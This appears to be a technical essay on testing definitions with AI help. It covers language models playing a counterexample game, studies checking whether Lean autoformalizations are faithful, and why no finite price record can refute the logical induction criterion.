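So far, human researchers have judged the odd cases, deciding that a liver does not optimise a bank balance and that an agent that does nothing is not intelligent. A language model can also judge such cases, and it can go through far more of them than any researcher has time for. How reliable its verdicts are is partly an empirical question. Drucker and Mahowald tested this on everyday concepts by having models play the counterexample game.

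### Verdicts on everyday concepts

The study used 20 concepts, ten nouns such as "weed" and ten verbs such as "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". Models then proposed counterexamples to each definition and revised it in a chain of rounds. In some chains, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, did both tasks for ten rounds. In others, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The models completed 7,200 rounds in total.

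Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 of the counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus chains, without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus accepted 60% of the same counterexamples.

The five people gave 300 ratings, and Opus's rating differed in 108 cases. In 96 of those, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. These counts imply that the human raters agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections but only 47% of its acceptances. A researcher could therefore let such a model throw out bad counterexamples, but would have to check the ones it kept.

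Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who reject nearly everything will often agree whatever the cases are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.42 between Opus and the majority of the human raters, and ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans. A majority vote is a steadier target than one person, so these figures don't quite show that Opus matched the humans better than they matched each other. When Opus was compared with the raters one at a time, kappa averaged 0.33, against 0.27 for two humans. Raw agreement was slightly higher between two humans (68%) than between Opus and a human (64%). By either measure, Opus was about as close to a typical rater as another person was.

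A split of 96 to 12 is too lopsided to be random noise, so Opus was clearly applying a laxer standard than the five human raters, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it accepts too much. For example, one counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it on the grounds that psychologists and ordinary speakers call such play a game, while four of the five raters said it was not a game. Many English speakers would agree with Opus, and the raters, four philosophers and a linguist at one university, are a small sample of the people whose usage gives the word its meaning.

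The human raters were not a reliable standard either. One definition of "accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought the mother was accusing the child and that the definition covered the case. The fifth pointed out that the definition was ambiguous, because it could require the speaker to say that the act was wrong or only to mention an act that was in fact wrong. Fluent speakers are unlikely to agree more about "optimiser" than these raters did about "accuse".

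### Fifty rounds of repair

Running the game longer did not help. In the chains that mixed three models, the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% in the first round to 9% in the last, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated the counterexamples' validity, so people would probably accept even fewer of them.

Valid counterexamples probably became rare because the models ran out of good objections and kept producing bad ones, rather than because the definitions had become nearly perfect. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy stopped rising after about two rounds, and its ratings of their conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Each bad objection still led to a repair, so the definitions turned into lists of special cases, even though the instructions forbade this.

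Some repairs also undid earlier ones. In the Opus chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds. Showing the models the full history of the chain made almost no difference. Opus's counterexamples were valid 35% of the time with the history and 36% without it.

Some concepts were much easier to attack than others. Over the ten rounds, 55% of Opus's counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" were valid, compared with 12% for "mistake", and separate chains for the same concept gave similar results. A low percentage could mean that the definitions are good or that the model is bad at attacking them, so researchers can't use a model's failure to find counterexamples to measure a definition's quality.

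Drucker and Mahowald did not ask people to play 50 quick rounds under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether philosophers would have done better. They point out that philosophers have improved their definitions of concepts such as causation, but over much longer periods. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 with stronger models. Researchers have tested some newer models on the related task of judging whether formal code has the intended meaning.

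### Code that compiles but is unfaithful

Mathematicians can write definitions and theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models now translate textbook mathematics into Lean, which researchers call *autoformalization*. If the code compiles, it is grammatical and does not combine incompatible things, such as by adding a number to a theorem. But it may still mean something different from the textbook.

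In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, which states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1, including 0 and 1. A faithful version in code states that if K is a nonempty compact set and f is a function continuous on K, then K contains some x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

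Without the condition "not empty", the code still compiles but the theorem is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no x. The English sentence also leaves the condition out, but mathematicians supply it without thinking.

Another faulty version swaps the order of two phrases: for every y in K there is some x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of any function, because x can be y itself, so it does not imply that f has a maximum.

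Trying to prove each version would expose the missing condition, because the theorem is false without it. It would not expose the swap, because the swapped version is true. Definitions are even harder to check this way, because they make no claim to prove. Suppose someone wants to define an optimal policy as one that does at least as well as *every* policy in every environment, but writes code that requires it to do at least as well as *some* policy. Every policy meets this condition, since it does as well as itself. The code still compiles, and under this definition AIXI can be proved optimal in one line.

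### Testing what follows from the code

People usually know some things that ought to follow from a definition or theorem statement. Mohammad and Sheikh have a language model read the English version and propose *probes*, statements that should follow from the theorem or imply it. Some probes test for a particular kind of error, such as a missing condition. A prover then checks whether each probe has the same relation to the code.

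In one example, the English version states that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, meaning that a single standard of "close enough" works for the whole interval. The code left out the word "closed". A probe exposed the error with the function 1/x on the interval from 0 to 1, excluding the endpoints. This function is continuous there but not uniformly continuous, because it rises ever more steeply near 0.

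A test of the method used 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, more than half of them deliberately distorted. The method caught 89.6% of the distorted statements and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, asking a language model for a direct verdict caught 63.3%, and trying to prove the statement caught 41.2%.

The method was also tested on 384 translations in which any errors were a model's own. Two experts judged these separately and agreed with a kappa of 0.81, far above any kappa in the Counterexample Game. The method's kappa with the experts was 0.77, and a language model's was 0.58. People evidently have a much firmer standard for whether code matches a mathematical sentence than for whether make-believe is a game.

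Mohammad and Sheikh report one error that the probes missed, in which the English theorem was about groups but the code used monoids. A *group* is a set with an operation, such as addition, in which every element has an inverse that cancels it. A *monoid* is similar but need not have inverses. For example, the whole numbers from 0 upwards form a monoid under addition but not a group, because nothing in the set cancels 1. The English theorem states that if a map between groups respects the operation and sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, then it sends no two elements to the same element.

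The version for monoids is false, though they treat this as a difference of convention that no probe could reveal. The map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b is a counterexample. Only (0, 0) goes to 0, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1. A better probe would have caught the error, so passing a finite list of probes shows only that the code has none of the faults the list covers.

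### Stating basic properties of a definition

Wentworth recommended testing a definition by proving its expected consequences. In *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026) tried the easier approach of stating basic properties without proving them.

Pan and colleagues had AI agents write Lean definitions for eight areas of mathematics, including Markov chains and error-correcting codes. Another agent then used each set of definitions to state increasingly advanced results, from basic properties up to recent research. A set passed if this agent never had to revise a definition, work around one or state a result unfaithfully. When the agents worked from the textbooks' wording, 40% of the sets passed. Pan and colleagues then rewrote the textbook definitions to include unstated conditions and edge cases, and 77.5% of the new sets passed. All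 16 sets that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote from the rewritten text passed. More than half of the original failures therefore seem to have come from conditions and edge cases that the textbooks left out.

A language model was also asked to predict which sets would pass. From the definitions alone it was right 65% of the time, hardly better than the 62% it would have scored by accepting everything. When it could also see the basic properties written in Lean, its accuracy rose to 85%. Adding more advanced results did not raise it further. Writing the basic properties and judging the result cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions. The basic properties probably helped because gaps in a definition become visible as soon as somebody tries to use it.

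The experiment measured how useful definitions are for later work, which is broader than faithfulness. A faithful definition can fail because it is awkward to use. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the predictions and did the later work they were judged against, although Pan and colleagues checked 20 of the reported failures by hand.

Someone also has to choose which properties to test. The faulty definition of an optimal policy would pass many sensible tests, since it implies that AIXI and the best policy for a known environment are both optimal. It would fail only if the chosen properties included a negative one, such as "some policies are not optimal". Leike and Hutter's theorem that every policy is Pareto optimal was a surprise partly because nobody had tested Pareto optimality for that property.

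### Linking phrases to code

A verdict on a whole definition does not show where the error is. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked models to link each phrase of a mathematical text to the matching Lean code and label each link faithful or unfaithful. Four experts spent about eight person-months preparing correct answers for 460 items.

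Of the eight models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found defects best. The overall verdicts implied by its links between text and code were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items, which is strong evidence that a machine can judge whether code matches a text. But Astra found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in only 4.5% of those with more than one. Its F1 score for defects, which combines the share of real defects it found with the share of its reports that were right, was 47.8%. It usually missed a defect because it had not linked the relevant phrase to the code, and less often because it had misjudged a link. A researcher who repaired only the defects Astra reported would often leave others in place.

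Many of the links depend on context. One algebra textbook uses F for either the real or the complex numbers, and a later theorem uses F without repeating the definition. The experts behind an earlier benchmark accepted code for that theorem that covered only the complex numbers. Other experts later judged the code unfaithful, so human verdicts on formal code can be wrong too.

Feng and colleagues also tested models on 146 items with the context withheld. Without it, 85 of the items had no right answer, because the code was faithful on one reading of the text and unfaithful on another. Astra identified only 28.2% of these as undecidable. When given the context for each reading in turn, it judged both correctly 96.9% of the time. It could apply either reading, but rarely detected such ambiguities. The human rater who found two meanings in the definition of "accuse" did detect one.

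This weakness would matter in agent theory, where Legg–Hutter intelligence is an undecidable item of this kind if no Turing machine is specified. A judge that assumed an ordinary machine without saying so would report that the definition correctly gives an idle agent a low score, although the score is high on some other machines.

### Comparing independent translations

A researcher can check a translation by asking for several and seeing whether they agree, but models often make the same mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this for specifications, which are formal descriptions of what a program should do. In one task, a model had to specify a program that returns the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Five of its 30 attempts were correct. Eight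 shared an error that allowed the answer −1 for every list, so the most common translation was wrong.

Dai and colleagues try to make the attempts more independent. For each task, they build two artificial languages from pieces of the model's earlier attempts. They design the languages so that replacing symbols isn't enough to translate a formula from one to the other. The model writes the specification separately in each language, and the method accepts the result only if an automatic solver proves the two versions equivalent.

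Researchers tested the method on an easier and a harder collection of programming tasks. They checked buggy programs against the accepted specifications that had allowed the correct outputs in tests. These specifications rejected 98.6% of the buggy programs on the easier tasks and 96.2% on the harder ones, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative method.

The drawback was that the method accepted at least one specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones. Choosing the most popular answer gave a result for 73% and 49%, but many of those answers must have been wrong, because the model's initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13%.

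Using two languages made shared mistakes less common but did not eliminate them. On the easier tasks, when both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time with one ordinary language and 21.9% of the time with two. On the harder tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Agreement between two translations is therefore evidence that they are faithful, but an error in the model's understanding of the task can still appear in both.

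### Why nobody can prove that code matches an intention

In one task that Dai and colleagues studied, a program must report whether one word contains another word or any rotation of it. A rotation moves letters from the front to the back, so "bca" is a rotation of "abc". The task description does not mention an empty second word. The model wrote ten specifications in each of two artificial languages. In one language, eight of the ten required the answer "no" for an empty second word, while in the other, all ten required "yes". Both answers are defensible, and only the user can say which one they intended.

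Dai and colleagues explain why no program can prove that a specification matches what the user intended. A specification determines a set of permitted inputs and outputs, and two specifications are equivalent if they determine the same set. A solver can often prove equivalence because formulas define both sets. The user's intention also determines a set, but only the user knows it. If the user writes the intention down as a formula, the solver can compare that formula with the code, but it still cannot prove that the formula matches the intention.

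Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 81 papers and reached the same conclusion in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*. They write that fully formal, automated verification of such a match "appears impossible even in principle", because the meaning of ordinary language is informal. They therefore distinguish true equivalence from a *validation criterion*, a computable test that approximates it.

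How good the approximation is depends on the task. In one of their examples, a model turns a story about a couple choosing between the opera and a football match into a program. There are only four combinations of choices, so a computer can settle whether the payoffs are right by checking them all, provided someone supplies the correct payoffs first. In another, a model translates a logic puzzle, and the test is whether a prover then reaches the right answer. A wrong translation can pass this test by luck.

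This doesn't show that the verdict must come from a human, because the argument only rules out a proof, and a human verdict isn't a proof either. Mensfelt and colleagues leave open whether machines could learn to compare informal and formal meanings as people do. Astra's 93.1% suggests that machines are already good at this when the text is precise and the context is complete.

Agent theory seldom has such a text to start from. A researcher has to turn an informal notion of pursuing a goal into a formula, and then turn the formula into code. The tests on Lean code cover only the second step. The Counterexample Game is closer to the first step, and neither the model nor the human raters gave consistent verdicts in it.

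More skill would not help with the empty word, because the text doesn't contain the answer. The user may not have thought about the case either, and would then be making a decision instead of reporting an intention. The same may be true of the mouse that always runs away from cheese. A model might predict very well whether MacDermott and colleagues would call the mouse goal-directed, but their answer depends on what they want the measure for. If they left that choice to a machine, they would be delegating a decision about the definition's purpose, rather than using the machine to discover a fact they had missed.

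### Automating the response to a monster

After people agree that a case is a counterexample, they still have to decide how to respond. Alison Pease tried to automate this step long before language models could do it. For a doctoral project at the University of Edinburgh, completed in 2007, Pease wrote a program in which several software agents play Lakatos's teacher and pupils. Each pupil starts with its own examples and forms conjectures about them, and the others search their own examples for counterexamples. The agents can then respond in ways Lakatos described, such as rejecting the case as not a genuine example ("monster-barring") or restricting the conjecture.

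Some of these responses are easy to program because they follow a set procedure. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) explains that monster-barring exploits vagueness in the concept the conjecture is about, such as "polyhedron", while monster-adjustment exploits vagueness in a concept used to define that one, such as "face". A program can try both kinds of change and calculate which save the conjecture.

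Choosing among changes that remove a counterexample is harder. For example, the claim that every even number is the sum of two primes fails for 2. A program could restrict the claim to even numbers above 2, which gives Goldbach's conjecture, or keep the wording and redefine "even number" to exclude 2. Mathematicians choose the restriction because 2 is plainly even and because the redefinition would complicate other theorems about even numbers. A program needs a rule that captures such reasons, which a programmer must write or the program must learn from examples.

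Choosing a promising repair is one small part of research judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured research judgment more broadly by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

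## Why no finite run can refute an asymptotic definition

Even an infallible judge could not tell whether a market is a logical inductor by watching it, because the answer depends on every price the market will ever set, and an observer sees only finitely many. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the exact definition needed to see how strict this limit is.

### The logical induction criterion

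The definition has four parts:

1. A *deductive process* is a program that keeps a record of proved sentences. On day n it outputs a finite set Dₙ, which includes all the earlier sets. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. A *market* is a program that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 dollar on every day. As before, a share in a true sentence is worth a dollar.
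3. A *trader* has a strategy for each day, which is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day into orders to buy and sell. The trader is *efficiently computable* if the time needed to write down the formula for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.
4. A trader *exploits* a market if it can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

Making the fourth part exact requires a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet. A *plausible world* on day n is any labelling of sentences as true or false that makes everything in Dₙ true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader's *plausible net worth* in that world is its cash plus the value its shares would have there. The trader exploits the market if its plausible net worths, over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a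 logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Valuing shares this way also rewards traders who spot inconsistent prices. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in sentence A at 20 cents each and ten in sentence B at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. The deductive process then proves "A or B". At least one of A and B is now true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. The trader has gained at least 5 dollars, even if the deductive process never proves either sentence on its own.

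The formulas must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price can only slightly change the order. Garrabrant and colleagues need this rule because a sentence can be about its own price. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so buying it is profitable, and false at 50 cents or more, so selling it is profitable. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. If a trader's formula is continuous, switching from buying to selling requires some price in between at which it does neither.

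### A thousand days of bad prices

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and a proof appears on day t. Before then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost everything it paid, which is less than t/2 dollars. From day t on, the sentence is true in every plausible world. Each share cost 50 cents and is worth a dollar, so after n days the trader has gained n/2 dollars. Its losses never exceed t/2 dollars and its profits grow without bound, so it exploits the market.

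The argument depends on the lower bound. If nobody could ever prove or refute the sentence, the trader's plausible net worth after n days would range from −n/2 to n/2. It would have no lower bound as n grows, and the trader would only be gambling.

Suppose someone has watched the market for 1,000 days, the proof appeared on one of them, and the trader is up 500 dollars. This does not show that the trader exploits the market, because the price may rise to a dollar on day 1,001 and stay there. The trader would then pay a dollar for each share and get a dollar's worth, so its net worth would stay at 500 dollars forever. Since its net worth would have an upper bound, the trader would not have exploited the market. Watching for a million days would not help, because a profit of 500,000 dollars is also finite.

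### Changing finitely many days

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in a theorem they call *closure under finite perturbations*. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on the 23rd day.

The proof starts with two markets, P and Q, whose prices agree from day N onwards, and a trader that exploits P. The task is to find a trader that exploits Q. The same trader almost works, but its formulas may keep referring to prices from before day N. For example, each day it might buy a number of shares of some sentence equal to that sentence's price on day 1. If that price differs between P and Q, the trader will place different orders in the two markets forever.

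The remedy is to give the new trader a table of P's prices before day N, which it uses wherever the old trader would look up an early price. The table has a fixed size, so the new trader is still efficient. From day N onwards, it places the same orders in Q as the old trader does in P, at the same prices. The two traders' net worths can therefore differ only by a bounded amount, due to what happened before day N. A bounded difference cannot remove a lower bound or create an upper one, so the new trader exploits Q.

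The table is a weak point in this proof, because a market may price infinitely many sentences on a single day, and no finite table can hold all those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues word the theorem slightly too strongly, and the following counterexample, which is not theirs, shows why. Let P be a logical inductor. For each day n from the second onwards, let χₙ be the sentence "P's price for this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". Let Q have the same prices as P from day 2, but on day 1 let it price every true χₙ at a dollar and every false one at zero. Q is a legitimate market, because a program can determine whether χₙ is true by calculating P's price for χₙ on day n.

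A trader in Q can now use the day-1 prices to tell which χₙ are true. On day n it looks up the day-1 price p of χₙ and orders 2p − 1 shares, so it buys one share if χₙ is true and sells one if it is false. On day n, a true χₙ costs less than 50 cents and is worth a dollar, while a false one sells for at least 50 cents and is worth nothing, so every trade earns at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles the sentence. If the trader waits for each sentence to be settled before it trades again, it never risks more than 50 cents. It therefore exploits Q, even though Q differs from P on only one day.

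Lakatos's method of lemma-incorporation repairs the theorem by adding a condition that the proof relies on, that the table is finite. The theorem holds if both markets give only finitely many sentences a price above zero on the days that differ, as the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct always does. It also holds for any two markets that differ in only finitely many prices. The second case is enough for any observer, since nobody can read infinitely many prices. If we overwrite the corresponding prices of a logical inductor with any finite record of prices, however absurd, the result is still a logical inductor. Every finite price history is therefore compatible with the definition.

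Every finite price history is also compatible with failing the definition, because whatever a market has done so far, it could price "1+1=2" at 50 cents from tomorrow on, forever.

### Safety and liveness

Many mathematical claims are easier to refute. The single case n = 40 refutes the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is always prime. Conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges, can often be refuted by a single example too. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe AI systems that search for such examples. Such a system adds and deletes edges, and its reward increases with the amount by which the graph violates the conjectured inequality. Any graph that violates the inequality refutes the conjecture, and anyone can check the violation by counting.

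Computer scientists separate such claims precisely from claims about the long run, because they face the same problem when monitoring a running program. According to *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), a *safety* property is one whose every violation shows up in some finite beginning of the run. "The program never prints a negative number" is a safety property, because a program that violates it must print a negative number at some point. A *liveness* property is one that a run can still satisfy after any finite beginning. "The program eventually prints an answer" is a liveness property, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may print an answer tomorrow.

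Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proposed the formal definition of liveness and proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a market's price for "1+1=2" might never fall below 40 cents and tend to a dollar. An observer could detect a fall below 40 cents on the day it happened, but no finite record could refute the claim that the price tends to a dollar.

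Being a logical inductor is a liveness property, because any finite price history can continue in a way that satisfies the definition. The safety part of the definition is therefore trivial, and no finite record can show that a market is not a logical inductor. A finite record can confirm some liveness properties, such as that a program eventually prints an answer, but it can't confirm that a market is a logical inductor, because any finite price history can also continue in a way that fails the definition.

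*The complexity of being monitorable* (2026) studies when a property is worth monitoring. It calls a property *monitorable* if, after any finite beginning, finitely many further steps can settle for good whether the property holds. No finite run can settle whether a process is a logical inductor. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives a simpler example of a property that no finite run can confirm or refute, namely that some event happens infinitely often. The asymptotic kinds of optimality proposed for AIXI also concern only the long run.

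### Counting the quantifiers

Another way to compare these claims is to write them with the phrases "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers, and count how often the two alternate:

| Claim | Form | What one finite case can do |
|---|---|---|
| n² + n + 41 is always prime | For every n | Refute it |
| This program halts | There is a step | Confirm it |
| The price is above 90 cents infinitely often | For every day, there is a later day | Neither |
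| The price tends to a dollar | For every margin, there is a day such that, for every later day | Neither |

The logical induction criterion needs at most three layers, like the last row. The derivation that follows uses two facts from Garrabrant and colleagues' paper but is not taken from it.

A program can list all the efficient traders. No program can decide in general whether another program is efficient, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and each pair defines a trader. If the program exceeds its limit on some day or outputs something that isn't a valid strategy, the trader does nothing that day. Every trader on the list is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader is on the list.

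A trader's lowest and highest plausible net worth on day n can be computed in finitely many steps. By then the trader has dealt in finitely many sentences, so only finitely many combinations of "true" and "false" can affect the value of its holdings.

Call these two numbers Lₖ(n) and Hₖ(n) for trader k on day n. A trader fails to exploit the market if its losses have no limit or if its profits do. The market is therefore a logical inductor exactly when the following holds:

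For every trader k and every loss b, there are a day n and a profit c such that, for every day m, either Lₖ(n) < −b or Hₖ(m) ≤ c.

If the trader's losses have no limit, then for every b there is a day n that makes the first option true. If its profits have a limit, setting c to that limit makes the second option true on every day. If the trader exploits the market, let b be a loss that it never exceeds. The first option then fails for every n, and for every c there is some day on which the second fails too.

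The condition has the form "for every, there is, for every", followed by a check that a computer can carry out. Logicians call this form Π⁰₃. An equivalent condition might need only two of these quantifiers, but one cannot be enough, because a finite record can neither refute nor confirm that a market meets the definition. If the definition were equivalent to "on every day, the prices so far pass some test", a market that failed it would fail on a particular day, and the prices up to that day would show the failure. If it were equivalent to "on some day, the prices so far pass some test", the prices up to that day would confirm that the market met it.

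### What a proof can refute

All of this applies to people who see only a market's prices. Someone who can also read the market's program may be able to prove much more. For example, a one-line program can price "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day. From that line, one can prove that a trader who buys one share a day will be up n/2 dollars after n days, for every n from t onwards, and will never lose as much as t/2 dollars. This short proof covers infinitely many days, so it establishes that the market is not a logical inductor.

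Another market could set the same price for 1,000 days and then behave perfectly. After 1,000 days the two markets' records would be identical, so studying the records could not tell them apart. Their programs differ, though, and the difference may be obvious to anyone who reads them.

Proofs can also establish that a market meets the definition, which nobody could learn by running its program. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process there is a program that is a logical inductor, and they describe how to write one.

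However, reading a market's code doesn't always show whether it is a logical inductor. For any computer program, we can build a market that copies a logical inductor until the program halts, then prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. This market is a logical inductor exactly when the program never halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts, so none can decide, for every market, whether it is a logical inductor.

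Some faulty markets can't be refuted by proof either. If we reverse the construction, the market has bad prices until the program halts and copies a logical inductor afterwards, so it is faulty exactly when the program never halts. Suppose a computer could list a system of true axioms that proved every faulty market faulty. Then we could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that its market is faulty. Since no method can decide this for every program, every such system leaves some faulty markets unrefuted.

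### What AI provers add

In late 2026, AI systems can find many mathematical proofs without human help. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is little more than a language model run in a loop. The model edits a file in Lean, and after each edit the computer reports any errors and what remains to be proved. When the model submits its proof, a separate program checks that it has no gaps, makes no extra assumptions and proves the original statement. If the check fails, a model summarises the progress and mistakes so far, and work continues from the same file until a proof passes or the budget runs out.

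The system proved 670 of the 672 problems in a collection from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The other two could not be solved. It also settled eight of 236 research problems marked as open in a public collection of conjectures. Successful attempts took up to 95 hours, and proofs were up to 7,124 lines long.

For some collections, the system can also submit a disproof, which is a proof that the statement is false. A critic of a market needs a disproof. The critic could write in Lean that a particular trader exploits a particular market and have the system search for a proof. A proof would establish a fact about all the market's future days, which no amount of watching could do.

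However, the finding would be formal and would leave the verdict on the definition open. Several of the disproofs that Moalla and colleagues report were very short because the Lean statement did not match the conjecture. One correctly disproved a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis, which did not refute the conjecture itself. A person had to recognise that the statement was at fault, and the maintainers of the collection have since corrected most errors of this kind.

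The market with the crib sheet is a similar case in agent theory. Q is provably not a logical inductor, although its prices from day 2 onwards match those of P, which is one. Q differs from P only in having answered infinitely many hard questions correctly on day 1. A critic could say that the definition is too narrow, because getting things right early should not count against a reasoner. A defender could answer that a reasoner who writes down the right answers and then offers bets that ignore them has a real defect. A prover can confirm that the trader exploits Q, but it can't determine which of the two is right about good reasoning.

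### A trillion days of nonsense

More worryingly, the closure theorem implies that a market can price "1+1=3" at a dollar for a trillion days and still be a logical inductor, as long as it behaves well afterwards. If we judge that such a market reasons badly, the definition is too broad.

That verdict is hard to resist for anyone who wants to judge a reasoner that will exist for a limited time. Every reasoner anybody builds will be like this, and it might spend its whole existence in the bad stretch. But the definition may be faithful for someone who wants to know what beliefs a reasoner should approach if it could think forever, because no finite stretch matters for that purpose.

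Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the case of the ruined 23rd day under the heading of dogmatism. Cromwell's rule, named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken", forbids complete certainty about anything that isn't proved or refuted. They concede that logical inductors can break this rule on any finite number of days.

"Logical Induction" proves that if a sentence can't be refuted, a logical inductor's price for it does not tend to zero. The proof uses a trader that starts with a dollar. It spends up to 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than its dollar in total. If the price tended to zero, the trader would end up buying an unlimited number of shares, each worth a dollar in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. It would then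 exploit the market, so the market could not be a logical inductor.

Their defence of the definition rests on theorems like this one. Other examples are:

- **Prices settle down.** If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. It would have to hold at most one share at a time. A trader who bought 10 shares before selling, then 100, then 1,000, would take ever larger risks, and its possible losses would have no limit.
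- **Prices run ahead of proof.** Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For each input n, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it may take an enormous number of days. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n nevertheless tends to a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.
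- **Prices match frequencies.** If no efficient method can predict certain far-off digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents before anyone has calculated the digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen desirable features, and logical inductors have the first twelve. The thirteenth requires a reasoner to approach certainty about a general claim as it sees more and more instances of it, but no computable reasoner whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can do this for every such claim. The list therefore contains a conflict similar to the one among the requirements for a measure of goal-directedness, so they had to give something up.

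The criterion is short and implies an impressive amount, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks it arbitrary, but doesn't address the objection that a logical inductor can begin with a trillion days of nonsense prices. Any theorem about all logical inductors must hold for that one too. Such theorems therefore can't rule out any finite stretch of bad prices, and can only guarantee behavior in the long run. Even the result about prices that run ahead of proof doesn't limit how long a market may take to start doing so. Garrabrant and colleagues grant that there is "ample room to disagree" about features that logical inductors have only asymptotically.

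### The cost of a deadline

The obvious remedy is to add a deadline, such as requiring the price of "1+1=2" to be above 99 cents from day 1,000 onwards. This is a safety property, so one low price after day 1,000 would show that a market fails the definition. But it also changes the definition. A logical inductor altered to give "1+1=2" a low price on day 1,001 alone would meet the original definition but not the new one. The choice of day 1,000 rather than, say, day 2,000 would also need a justification.

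A deadline for every theorem is impossible if a program has to calculate the deadlines. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by showing that such a program could do something that no program can do. Suppose it could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which a logical inductor's price for the sentence is always within that margin of a dollar, provided that the sentence is a theorem. To find out whether a given sentence is a theorem, one could run two searches side by side:

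1. Search for a proof of the sentence.
2. Search for a day on which its price misses one of the deadlines.

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't, its price converges to less than a dollar, so it eventually misses a deadline and the second search succeeds. One of the searches therefore always succeeds, and which one succeeds shows whether the sentence is a theorem. But no program can decide this for every sentence of a theory that can describe all computations. Nothing could therefore satisfy a definition that combined the criterion with computable deadlines for all theorems.

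Counting each deadline from the day the proof appears would avoid this difficulty. But a market could then meet every deadline by pricing each sentence at zero until it is proved and at a dollar from then on. Such a market would never anticipate a proof, and anticipating proofs is the main purpose of logical inductors.

A more promising remedy draws on how Garrabrant and colleagues build their logical inductor. They combine all the traders on the list into one *supertrader*. It includes a version of each trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The version of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), so later traders and larger budgets count for less. The market sets prices each day so that the supertrader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, which keeps its total profit below a dollar. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the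 supertrader would too, so no efficient trader does.

One could use this limit as the definition, requiring that the supertrader never be more than a dollar ahead in any plausible world. Anybody could then test a market by calculating the supertrader's position each day, and a single day above the limit would show that the market fails. Any market that passes forever is a logical inductor, provided it prices only finitely many sentences above zero each day. The market that Garrabrant and colleagues built passes.

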